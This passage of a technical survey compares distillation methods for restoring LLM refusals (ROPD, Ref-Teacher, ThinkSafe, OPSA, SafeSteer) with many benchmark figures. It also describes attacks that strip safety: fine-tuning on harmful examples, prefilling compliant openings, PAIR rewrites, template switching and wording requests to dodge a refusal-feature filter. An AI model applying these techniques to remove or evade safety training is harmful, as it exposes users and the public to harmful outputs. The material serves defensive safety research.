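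Ref-Teacher assumes that the provider can intervene while the model is learning its task. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, propose Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD) for a model that has already learned from contaminated data. To simulate an attack, they fine-tuned each of three instruction-tuned and safety-tuned models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it) on a task, such as turning questions into SQL queries, together with 1,500 harmful BeaverTails examples. The models learned the task, and their ASR rose to between 60% and 65%.

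Distillation starts from this compromised model, so the student has already had instruction tuning, safety tuning and then training that damaged its refusals. The student has two frozen teachers. The original aligned model supplies the targets for harmful prompts, and a copy of the compromised model supplies them for task prompts. Guo and colleagues use the term "routing" for choosing the teacher by a label on each training example that gives its source.

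Routing amounts to the general two-term loss with forward KL in both terms. The copy of the compromised model is the reference for the KL anchor. Because the loss averages over all examples, the ratio of task examples to harmful ones replaces the coefficient λ. In a run with 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful ones, the anchor had five times the weight of the refusal term.

### The top-K loss with a tail bucket

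At each position, the program keeps the K tokens that the chosen teacher finds most probable (50 in the ablation runs) and pools all the others into one bucket. If Q is the teacher's distribution, S the student's, and q and s their total probabilities outside the top K, the loss is

ℓ = Σ Q(v) · log( Q(v) / S(v) ) + q · log( q / s ),

where the sum runs over the K kept tokens.

Take K = 2 at the start of a reply to a harmful prompt. The aligned teacher gives 0.60 to "I cannot" and 0.35 to "I apologize" (treating each as one token), which leaves 0.05 for the bucket. The compromised student gives them 0.02 and 0.01, with 0.97 in the bucket. Then

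ℓ = 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.02) + 0.35 · ln(0.35/0.01) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.97) = 2.04 + 1.24 − 0.15 ≈ 3.14 nats.

Rescaling the kept probabilities instead of using a bucket would give a loss of only 0.003 nats.

The bucket also affects tokens that are not on the list. For a token v inside it, the gradient on the student's logit is S(v) · (1 − q/s). If "Sure" has 0.90 of the student's probability, the gradient is 0.90 · (1 − 0.05/0.97) ≈ 0.85, which pushes the logit down strongly. The gradient falls to zero as the student's bucket shrinks to 0.05. From then on, the loss is the same whether the remaining 5% is on "Sure" or on a harmless question back to the user. Keeping 50 tokens reduces this problem because fewer plausible openings fall outside the list.

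### Training on a fixed corpus

Despite its name, ROPD as published is off-policy distillation, in the terms used so far. Its algorithm draws batches from a fixed corpus, selects a teacher for each example and updates the student, which never writes a reply during training. Its results therefore don't show whether training on student-written text helps.

An on-policy stage might help here. The compromised student answers most harmful requests, so it would start many harmful responses for the aligned teacher to correct.

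### Prompt templates absent from training

A chat program places a user's message inside a template, a fixed arrangement of labels and instructions. An attacker may train harmful behaviour into a model under one template while the person repairing it uses another. Templates can weaken refusals even when distillation uses only harmless data, but Guo and colleagues study deliberate attacks. They use a minimal template, the model's own chat template and a custom template written by the attacker.

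In one experiment, they attacked and repaired Llama-2 under its chat template, then tested it under all three templates, two of which were new to the student. The table compares ROPD with SSRD, which corrects a model's internal representations, and RESTA, which adds a precomputed "safety vector" to its weights. Cells for the repaired models give ASR, then the share of SQL queries that exactly match the correct answer.

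| Template at test time | Original model, ASR | ROPD | SSRD | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (used in training) | 1.7% | 2.4% / 62.6% | 3.1% / 58.2% | 6.3% / 60.0% |
| Minimal (new) | 18.6% | 19.7% / 59.8% | 22.3% / 45.8% | 24.1% / 35.1% |
| Custom (new) | 0.9% | 0.9% / 62.1% | 1.1% / 57.5% | 0.6% / 58.4% |

ROPD's clearest advantage is in SQL, where it loses less than three points under the minimal template. Its ASR with that template is 19.7%, which Guo and colleagues treat as evidence that the repair depends on the prompt. But the original model, which is the teacher, had an ASR of 18.6% with the same template, so the student is almost as safe as its teacher and shares its weakness there. A better repair method with the same teacher would have little room to improve safety.

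The results are worse when the repair itself uses the wrong template. After an attack on Llama-2 under the chat template, ASR under that template was 62.1%. A repair with 1,500 examples lowered it to 2.4% when it used the chat template, but only to 35.6% when it used the minimal template. Using all 6,500 examples with the minimal template still left ASR at 26.0%. More data did not always help even when the templates matched, since a run with 3,250 examples ended at 9.3%, worse than the run with 1,500. Differences of a few points between methods may therefore be due to chance.

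In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues test each model under the template used to repair it. A Llama-2 model attacked under the custom template and repaired under the chat template has an ASR of 2.3%, but this was measured under the chat template. The attack may still work under the custom template.

They attribute ROPD's robustness to the aligned teacher refusing in much the same way whatever the template, but the original models' refusals vary widely between templates. Llama-2 is eleven times as likely to give a harmful answer under the minimal template as under its chat template, and Gemma-2's ASR is 2.4% under its chat template but 49.9% under the custom one. One Gemma-2 model that was attacked and repaired under the custom template had an ASR of 9.3% under that template. Copying alone cannot explain why a student became so much safer than its teacher, so something else in the training,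 perhaps the stored replies, must have contributed.

### Correct answers or a frozen copy

The two methods protect ordinary behaviour differently. One trains the model on correct answers, and the other trains it to match a frozen copy of itself. Suppose the correct next token in an SQL query is "WHERE", and the model gives it a probability of 0.70 before safety training. The loss on the correct answer has a gradient of 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, so training keeps improving the model. The loss against the frozen copy has a gradient of zero, because the model and the copy are still identical. If safety training then lowers the probability to 0.60, the gradients become −0.40 and −0.10. Matching the frozen copy only restores the probability to 0.70, although a higher probability would be better.

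Ref-Teacher needs ground-truth answers because its student is a base model that hasn't learned the task yet. ROPD's student already has the skill, so a copy of that student can be used to preserve it. The copy also gives a full distribution at each position, which helps keep acceptable alternatives as well as the one answer in the dataset. However, it also preserves the compromised model's mistakes.

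Guo and colleagues' ablation gives some idea of the cost. Attacking and repairing Llama-2 under the minimal template, they compared three arrangements of teachers.

| Teachers | ASR | SQL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model and compromised copy (ROPD) | 20.1% | 60.7% |
| Aligned model and teacher trained on clean SQL data | 25.3% | 69.2% |
| Aligned model only, no task data | 23.0% | 56.3% |

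The compromised model scored 60.3% before the repair, so ROPD left its accuracy almost unchanged. The anchor had a fairly small loss to prevent here, since accuracy fell by only four points without any task data. The teacher trained on clean data raised accuracy by almost nine points because its targets were better than the student's own predictions. None of the three runs trained the student directly on correct SQL answers, so they do not show whether a clean teacher is better than the labels it learned from.

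Neither form of protection extends far beyond the chosen task. A Ref-Teacher student could become worse at translation while learning arithmetic, and its loss would not penalise the decline. ROPD's anchor covers only the task prompts in its corpus. Both studies mainly measure ASR and task accuracy, which would not reveal over-refusal outside the task.

### Access to a safe teacher and correct labels

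A provider using Ref-Teacher needs base weights and thousands of prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless, but does not need an existing safe model. Ready-made teachers worked less well. LlamaGuard3, a model built to classify harmful content, gave the Llama3-8B student an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.4%, compared with 0.5% for the purpose-built teacher. With Llama3-8B-Instruct as both teacher and starting model, ASR fell only from 18.7% to 13.9%. The researchers attribute these weaker results to less accurate filtering.

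ROPD needs the original aligned model, which is easy to obtain if the compromised model descends from a known public release. A customer who does not know where a specialised model came from may have no suitable safety teacher. ROPD also takes its source labels as given, whereas Ref-Teacher predicts which customer prompts are harmful.

Mislabelling a harmful prompt as harmless does more damage than the reverse. If a harmful prompt passes Ref-Teacher's filter, the student trains on the harmful answer. If ROPD treats one as task data, the compromised copy teaches the student to keep answering it. When a harmless prompt is labelled harmful, Ref-Teacher discards it, while ROPD sends it to the aligned model, which will usually answer helpfully. Discarding can still waste a lot of data. Ref-Teacher's filter removed 2.3% of harmless GSM8K prompts but 23% of those from AlpacaEval, a collection of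 general instructions.

The filter caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts in these tests, but those prompts came from BeaverTails, the same source as the harmful prompts used to train the teacher. An attacker could choose different kinds of requests, or word them so that their vectors point away from the refusal feature. The researchers acknowledge that an attack aimed at this feature could compromise the method. Because the filter provides most of the protection, the soft labels probably would not compensate if it failed.

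## A model as its own safety teacher: ThinkSafe and OPSA

ROPD needs a copy of the model from before its safety was damaged, and Ref-Teacher needs a teacher built for the purpose. A model that still refuses harmful requests when instructed to can do without either. Researchers can use its behaviour with the instruction to train it to refuse without the instruction. Anthropic's context distillation uses the same idea, but here the training data include harmful requests, and the hidden instruction is explicitly to refuse them.

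ThinkSafe and OPSA both apply self-teaching to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The students came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. All had been through post-training and already refused some harmful requests, so none was a base model, although the OPSA paper labels some of them "Base".

### Why another model's refusals can damage reasoning

Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals. Restoring them with further training can make its reasoning worse, which researchers call the safety tax. One explanation is that an outside teacher reasons and writes differently from the student, so copying the teacher pulls the student away from its usual way of solving problems.

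*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having two models of similar size write safety data for each other. Training on data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average score on four reasoning benchmarks by 22.6 points, from 64.9% to about 42%. The teacher scored 53.8%, so the student lost more than it would have by dropping to the teacher's level. When the models swapped roles, the DeepSeek student became safer but also lost reasoning ability.

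### ThinkSafe's self-written refusals

ThinkSafe builds its training data from the student's own replies.

1. The researchers put a hidden instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the student writes one reply, including its reasoning. For harmless prompts, the copy replies without any instruction.
2. A guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, checks every reply, and the researchers discard those it classes as unsafe.
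3. The student trains on the remaining replies with the ordinary next-token loss. It never sees the hidden instruction.

This is off-policy distillation with hard labels. The standard version has no log-probability target or KL anchor, but the replies to harmless prompts have a similar effect to an anchor because the starting model wrote them.

The hidden instruction is essential. With it, the guard rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's replies to harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction. They sampled five replies to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of being kept, so the remaining prompts are mostly ones the model already answers safely.

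The safety average is the mean of a model's attack success rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak and its refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests, so lower is better. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 19.6% to 4.5%, while filtering alone raised it to 21.3%. The average can be misleading for weak models, since a model that refused everything would score 25%.

The reasoning in the refusals also helped most students. Removing it from the training data worsened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's safety average from 19.1% to 33.7% (lower is better) and lowered its reasoning score by more than three points. For Qwen3-0.6B, removing it slightly improved safety but lowered the reasoning score by two points.

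### The closest acceptable target

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument for training on the student's own filtered replies. Let p be the starting model's distribution over whole replies to a prompt, and let a be the probability that the filter accepts a reply. Rescaling the accepted replies so that their probabilities sum to one gives the filtered distribution p⁺. For any target distribution r that contains only accepted replies,

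KL(r || p) = −ln a + KL(r || p⁺).

The first term is the same for every acceptable target. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own filtered replies are the acceptable target closest to its original behaviour.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful prompt 80% of the time, refuses briefly 15% of the time and refuses with an explanation 5% of the time. The filter accepts 20% of its replies, so the filtered target has 75% brief refusals and 25% explained ones. The target's KL from the starting model is −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats. An outside teacher that explains 90% of its refusals would give a target 2.56 nats away, which is 0.95 nats farther.

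ThinkSafe's target for harmful prompts differs slightly from p⁺ because the hidden instruction can change the mix of refusals. If the model with the instruction refuses briefly 60% of the time and with an explanation 30% of the time, the filtered target becomes two-thirds brief and one-third explained, and the excess is only 0.017 nats. The excess would be zero if the instruction multiplied the probability of every accepted reply by the same factor.

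This leads to a condition for beating an outside teacher. Let h be the share of harmful prompts in the training data. Let G_b and G_h be the outside teacher's average excess on benign and harmful prompts, and let H be the average excess that the hidden instruction causes on harmful ones. ThinkSafe has no excess on benign prompts, so its target is closer on average when

(1 − h) · G_b + h · G_h > h · H.

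The condition does not include model size, which is consistent with the large loss Qwen3-1.7B had with a teacher of similar size. An instruction that forced refusals into a very unusual style could make H large enough for the outside teacher to work better.

The theorem compares training targets and does not predict how well the trained student will reason. Lee and colleagues did not estimate the three quantities in the condition, but they measured perplexity under the starting model as a rough guide. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written by a larger teacher. But perplexity also depends on the entropy of the text. ThinkSafe's sampling settings favoured the most probable tokens, which reduces entropy, so part of the gap may come from less varied text. Because of those settings, the samples for harmless prompts also do not come exactly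 from p, so their excess is small at best instead of zero.

### ThinkSafe's results and the value of a KL anchor

Lee and colleagues trained low-rank adapters and left the original weights unchanged. Qwen3-8B's ASR on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, while its average reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. It refused 1.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 0.4% before training. Training the same model on SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model, raised its HarmBench ASR to 41.2%. ThinkSafe was less effective on Qwen3-0.6B, whose ASR fell from 68.4% to 40.4%.

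ThinkSafe had the best safety average on six of the seven main students. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 did better, averaging 13.6% to ThinkSafe's 19.1% (lower is better). However, the STAR-1 student refused 12% of harmless requests, while the ThinkSafe student refused 1.6%.

In another experiment, the researchers added a KL anchor by replacing the next-token loss on harmless prompts with the forward KL from the frozen reference to the student. They computed it over the whole vocabulary, still on text generated by the reference. They also ran an on-policy version of the whole method, in which the student generated the replies and a frozen teacher scored each token with reverse KL. The teacher's input included the hidden instruction only for harmful prompts. The last row of the table shows GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on whether the guard classified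 the reply as safe.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL anchor | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |

The anchor improved both safety and reasoning with little overhead. With it, the off-policy method matched the on-policy one, which took more than ten times as long. These are single runs on one small model, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Even so, the results suggest that much of the benefit for reasoning can come from matching full distributions on ordinary prompts, without the student writing new text throughout training.

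### OPSA's two hidden contexts

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that fixed training text is itself a cause of the safety tax, even when the student wrote it. Their method, OPSA, has the student write every training reply. A frozen copy of the starting model then scores each token, with a privileged context placed before the prompt. For prompt x and reply y, the loss is

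L = mean over x, and over y written by the student, of Σ D( T(·|c, x, y so far), S(·|x, y so far) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. The context c depends on whether the training data label the prompt as harmful or benign. For a harmful prompt, it tells the teacher to give a brief, clear refusal, and it rules out safer or educational versions, academic discussion and partial help with disclaimers. For a benign prompt, it tells the teacher to respond directly and completely, without refusing or adding safety warnings.

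The second context makes this part of the loss different from a KL anchor. OPSA's teacher has an extra instruction, so its predictions differ from the student's even at the first training step. The loss can therefore push the student towards helping with harmless requests it would previously have refused. It can also change ordinary behaviour in ways an anchor would penalise, for example by removing a useful warning.

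Fu and colleagues write D as forward KL, but their main runs use an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. They compared forward KL, reverse KL and the mixture on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Divergence | Average ASR | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.83% | 10.25% |
| Reverse KL | 13.55% | 8.49% |
| Equal mixture | 15.42% | 6.41% |

They chose the mixture because it refused the fewest harmless requests. It is odd that a mixture of two losses would give results outside the range of those from each loss alone, and chance may explain some of the differences. Forward KL also gave a lower ASR than reverse KL, whereas Qin and colleagues found the opposite in their multilingual comparison.

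### OPSA against ThinkSafe and SafeChain

In the main comparison, every method used the SafeChain prompts and updated all of the students' weights. ASR is the average over HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. Over-refusal is the average over XSTest and the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. Reasoning covers mathematics, science and programming. Each cell gives ASR, over-refusal and reasoning, all in per cent.

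| Student | Starting model | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 1.7 / 51.7 | 46.7 / 2.5 / 39.1 | 19.0 / 14.8 / 44.3 | 15.4 / 6.4 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 0.2 / 71.4 | 40.5 / 1.3 / 66.3 | 13.8 / 4.6 / 67.8 | 3.9 / 11.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 0.8 / 84.0 | 34.0 / 0.8 / 84.3 | 1.1 / 8.1 / 83.3 | 1.9 / 6.2 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 0.7 / 61.2 | 51.1 / 2.6 / 59.8 | 42.0 / 13.9 / 57.6 | 32.3 / 6.3 / 60.9 |
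| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 0.3 / 73.0 | 34.4 / 1.1 / 69.5 | 10.0 / 8.0 / 71.1 | 8.8 / 4.1 / 71.8 |

All five students reasoned better after training with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. OPSA also gave lower ASR on every student except Qwen3-8B, and lower over-refusal on every student except Qwen3-1.7B, which refused more than twice as many harmless requests with OPSA as with ThinkSafe. Both methods made every student refuse more harmless requests than before. SafeChain barely changed over-refusal but left ASR far higher.

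Fu and colleagues credit OPSA's advantage to training on text written by the current student. But OPSA also matches full distributions where ThinkSafe uses hard labels, and it adds a context that discourages refusals of harmless prompts. That context could by itself explain much of the difference in over-refusal. In Lee and colleagues' on-policy test, which had no such context, switching to student-written text and reverse KL improved the safety average by less than a point. A comparison with ThinkSafe using OPSA's two contexts would be useful but is missing.

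The clearest evidence for on-policy text comes from prefilling attacks, which force the model to begin in a compliant way. The attack used here started the model's reasoning with a sentence about providing clear instructions. ThinkSafe's ASR was 14.3% on R1-Distill-1.5B and 8.2% on R1-Distill-8B, while OPSA's was 3.6% and 0.4%. The OPSA versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 0%. These results would be expected if students trained on their own replies learn to return to a refusal after a compliant start. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five students against PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request.

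Student-written text also has drawbacks. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance collapses late in an unsafe reply, plausibly because the teacher has to continue the student's text. After several unsafe paragraphs, compliance may be the more likely continuation even when the teacher has been instructed to refuse. The paper also found that hidden instructions change the teacher's style, so much of the loss comes from differences in wording unrelated to safety. Fu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the useful signal comes early. On replies from Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts, the divergence between the safety-prompted teacher and the starting model peaked in the first ten tokens and fell after about the thirtieth. Some methods try to exploit this by restricting the loss to selected tokens.

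### Teacher flip rate

If an instruction doesn't make the teacher refuse, the student can't learn much from it. Fu and colleagues therefore propose a test that requires no training. They measure the teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers harmfully on its own but safely with the privileged context. If the model answers 70 of 100 prompts harmfully and a context makes 50 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%.

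The rate can rank contexts for one model, but it is a poor way to compare models. In this example it can't exceed 70%, and a model that was unsafe on only 20 prompts could never score above 20%. The rate also leaves out harmless prompts.

GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate contexts of varying strength, length and style. Fu and colleagues picked three, with low, medium and high flip rates, and trained three students with each. The weakest context's instruction was to "never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently", and the strongest was the strict context used in the main runs. The table gives results for the weak, medium and strong contexts in that order.

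| Student | Flip rate | HarmBench ASR after training | Refusal of harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11% / 71% / 78% | 73% / 11% / 5% | 0% / 25% / 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% / 58% / 66% | 42% / 16% / 9% | 0% / 9% / 19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9% / 35% / 54% | 76% / 40% / 35% | 4% / 17% / 17% |

For each student, a higher flip rate went with less harm after training, with a rank correlation of −1.00. But with only three contexts, a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in six. The three students are not independent tests either, because they used the same contexts and the flip rates ranked those contexts in the same order each time. The results are convincing evidence that a context that rarely works makes a poor teacher, but much weaker evidence that the flip rate is reliable for choosing between two fairly good contexts.

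Fu and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that over-refusal did not increase with the flip rate. On all three students, the strong context produced more refusals of harmless prompts than the weak one, on both WildJailbreak and XSTest. Choosing a context by flip rate alone could therefore mean choosing one that makes the student too cautious. The flip rates also came from HarmBench, one of the benchmarks in the final tests, so OPSA's HarmBench results may be slightly inflated. This is less of a concern for its gains on StrongReject.

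### Is unfamiliar text really the cause?

The explanation for the safety tax so far has been that outside text is improbable under the student's own distribution. In separate experiments from 2026, researchers tested this with ordinary chat data. They trained students on other models' replies to Alpaca instructions, then evaluated them on 200 problems from each of several benchmarks. Most of the tests used models that were already post-trained, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507.

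The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and instruction following, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. The perplexity of the teacher's text under the student only weakly predicted how much ability the student lost. For example, lists of three-digit numbers written by another model had a higher perplexity than that model's chat replies but did much less damage. Weak teachers did not fully explain the losses either, because Qwen students also declined after training on text from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger models.

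The researchers tentatively concluded that the students had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning and were bad at using it. A small amount of training on a student's own earlier replies usually restored most of its performance, so the underlying ability was still there. The researchers also gave students a hidden instruction to write like a pirate, then trained them on the resulting replies with the instruction removed. This did little harm except on the instruction-following test, which penalises that style.

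These results weaken perplexity as evidence for ThinkSafe, but they don't weaken the KL result. The two measures can differ when the text contains random numbers. If the teacher and student both give equal probability to each of 1,000 numbers, the perplexity per number is 1,000, but the KL between them is zero. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) found that forgetting depends on the KL between the fine-tuned model and the starting model on the new task. This KL is much closer than perplexity to the quantity ThinkSafe's target minimises, provided the student learns the target well. The distribution-mismatch explanation is therefore more convincing in a narrower form, in which the damage comes from changing how the model reasons rather than from improbable text in general.

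The pirate experiment supports ThinkSafe's use of refusals that the student wrote under a hidden instruction, and counts against Fu and colleagues' claim that fixed text is harmful in itself. In Fu and colleagues' test, ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K score from 79.1% to 69.8%, but in Lee and colleagues' test the score barely changed, at 72.4% compared with 72.5%. A likely reason is that Fu and colleagues updated all of the weights, while Lee and colleagues trained only adapters. The strength of training matters too, as *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability from fine-tuning on a specialised subject. Since the 2026 chat experiments did not train models to refuse, their findings may not fully apply to safety data.

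### A written policy as the hidden context

The privileged context can also be a full safety policy. *PolicyAlign* gives the teacher a written policy, such as rules for legal advice, and has it score replies that the student writes without the policy. A strong language model first generates requests that would violate the policy. The researchers then keep the requests for which the student's average log-probability per token is most clearly higher for its own reply than for the teacher's. The loss is reverse KL over the student's 256 most probable tokens.

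The students were instruction-tuned models, although the results table calls them "Base". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 62.3% to 12.4%, while its mathematics score rose slightly. Compliance with harmless XSTest requests fell from 94.4% to 88.8%. The first teacher, which was the starting model with the policy in its prompt, had a WildJailbreak ASR of 33.3%. The student became safer than this teacher, possibly because the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's, which lets the teacher improve during training, unlike the frozen teacher in OPSA.

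### Whether a base model could teach itself

None of these studies began with a base model. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model with no safety training may have too little latent safety knowledge for a hidden instruction to bring out. Fu and colleagues expect less benefit for models whose later training has overwritten more of their safety knowledge.

Some base models probably do have enough, since the three base checkpoints described earlier all refused a good share of harmful requests without any instruction. But a base model might continue an instruction to refuse as if it were part of a document, instead of following it. A few example conversations that include refusals may work better as the hidden context, much as Anthropic's example conversations made base models behave like assistants.

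The two methods would fail in different ways on a base model that cannot refuse. ThinkSafe would run short of data. If the filter accepted one reply in a hundred, each usable refusal would take about a hundred attempts, and even the closest acceptable target would be 4.6 nats from the starting model. OPSA has no filter, so the student would copy whatever the teacher predicted, including compliance or rambling. Measuring the base model's flip rate before training would reveal this problem with little compute, provided the "safe” replies were also checked to be real refusals and not incoherent text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model with a very low flip rate may first need an outside teacher or reinforcement learning with safety rewards.

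## Limiting the loss to the tokens that decide a refusal: SafeSteer

OPSA's teacher differed most from the student in the first ten tokens of a reply, yet OPSA trained on every token. Much of that training may change how the model writes and reasons while doing little for safety. SafeSteer limits the loss to 50 tokens of the vocabulary, and EOPSA limits it to a few positions in each reply. Both methods follow from research on where in a reply safety tuning takes effect.

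### How deep safety tuning reaches

Qi and colleagues compared safety-tuned Llama and Gemma models with the base models they came from. They took harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and computed KL(safety-tuned || base) at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-tuned model predicted much the same next words as the base model.

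How developers collect training data helps explain it. People who write example refusals have no reason to write one that begins after a paragraph of compliance. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once is never penalised for what it would have written after a compliant opening.

Shallow refusals are easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the first tokens changed most. They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that keeps those tokens close to the original model. It multiplies the ordinary next-token gradient at position t by

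w_t = 2 / ( 1 + ( S(y_t) / R(y_t) )^β_t ),

where y_t is the token in the training data, S is the model in training and R is a frozen copy of the original. The constant β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. Suppose training has raised the probability of a harmful token from 0.01 to 0.10. The weight is then 2/(1 + 100) = 0.02 if the token is among the second to fifth, but 0.89 if it comes later. Learning nearly stops at the early positions and continues at the others.

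With this constraint, the same kind of attack had an ASR of 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. The constraint sometimes reduced performance on harmless tasks slightly. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

The constraint protects shallow refusals but doesn't make them deeper. To deepen them, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 harmful prompts with refusals, and half of the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. When they forced the model to begin with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

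### Tokens that the base model still favours

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, look for the parts of a reply that safety tuning failed to change. They define base-favoured tokens as those that the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-tuned model does. On harmful prompts, they counted about 45 at the start of a reply and 35 after fifteen tokens, compared with 30 and 25 on harmless prompts. The most common were the end-of-text token, line breaks, brackets and other formatting, and few were harmful words.

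These counts are weak evidence that safety tuning stopped too early. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of a refusal lowers that of other tokens, and the base model will then give some of those tokens a higher probability than the tuned model does. The counts were also highest at the start, where safety tuning had changed the model most. Part of the difference may not come from safety tuning, since the analysis compares Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are from different releases.

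An intervention gives stronger evidence that the tokens matter. Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of base-favoured tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text. ASR with a forced four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 66.8%.

To get this effect without running two models, they trained the student on a hybrid teacher with logits

z_teacher = 1.2 · z_aligned − 0.2 · z_base = z_aligned + 0.2 · ( z_aligned − z_base ).

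The hybrid teacher amplifies the changes made by safety tuning. If the aligned model refuses with probability 0.50 and the base model with probability 0.01, the teacher refuses with probability 0.71. The student minimises the reverse KL divergence to this teacher plus a penalty on the squared logits of the 100 tokens the base model favours most.

The teacher's contribution to the safety gain is unclear because the text for the KL term came from GSM8K, and on mathematics problems the teacher serves mainly as a KL anchor. The refusal signal comes from the squared-logit penalty, which Bach and colleagues applied to 330 harmful prompts with harmful answers. That penalty is crude because it pulls each logit towards zero, which doesn't correspond to any particular probability. For example, it would make a token with a logit of −4 more likely.

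All four students were instruction-tuned. Under a stronger attack that forced a longer opening, ASR fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method reduced ASR to 0.5%, close to the 0.8% that Bach and colleagues measured for Qi and colleagues' simpler training on late refusals.

### SafeSteer's teacher and its 50 tokens

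*SafeSteer*, from June 2026, keeps the distillation loss but applies it only to words typical of refusals. Its students were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. All four were instruction-tuned and already refused most harmful requests, although the paper calls them base models.

The teacher is a copy of the student with one change to its internal activity. The researchers used 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a refusal direction, d, which is similar to Ref-Teacher's refusal feature. At one chosen layer, they add d to the vector h for every token:

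h* = h + d.

The later layers then process h* as usual. The four steered models had average ASRs between 0% and 0.07%, compared with 0.69% to 4.46% when the same models were given a safety instruction instead. That instruction was mild, telling the model never to produce harmful content. A stricter one like OPSA's might have narrowed the gap.

To choose the 50 tokens, the researchers proceed as follows.

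1. The steered teacher writes eight replies to each of 160 harmless instructions. Nearly all are refusals.
2. At each of the first seven positions (five for the Llama models), they compute log( T(v) / S₀(v) ) for every token v, where T is the teacher and S₀ is the starting model.
3. The 200 tokens with the highest values at that position get one vote each.
4. The 50 tokens with the most votes overall form the set W.

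Voting limits the influence of extreme ratios. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ has a log ratio of 9.2, even though either model is very unlikely to generate it. That rise earns the token a single vote, and it makes the list only if it gets votes at many positions.

The number of positions affects which words rank highest. With only the first position, the list consisted of openings such as "I" and "Sorry". With seven, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" moved to the top, so the loss also covers the reasons for a refusal.

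The procedure can fail if the unsteered model writes the replies. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the list then filled with line breaks. Training on it taught the student to insert empty paragraphs and raised its ASR on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%. Formatting tokens also dominated Bach and colleagues' counts, which suggests that a difference between two models' probabilities is a poor guide to safety unless the text comes from a model that is refusing.

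Training uses 100 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The student writes eight replies to each, and the loss at each position is

ℓ = Σ S(v) · log( S(v) / T(v) ), summed over the 50 tokens in W.

With four prompts per batch and one pass over the data, the whole run takes 25 updates.

### What the printed loss rewards

This sum has the same form as reverse KL but leaves out most of the vocabulary. It is not a divergence, because neither the student's nor the teacher's probabilities on W add up to one. The sum can therefore be negative, and it is not lowest when the student matches the teacher.

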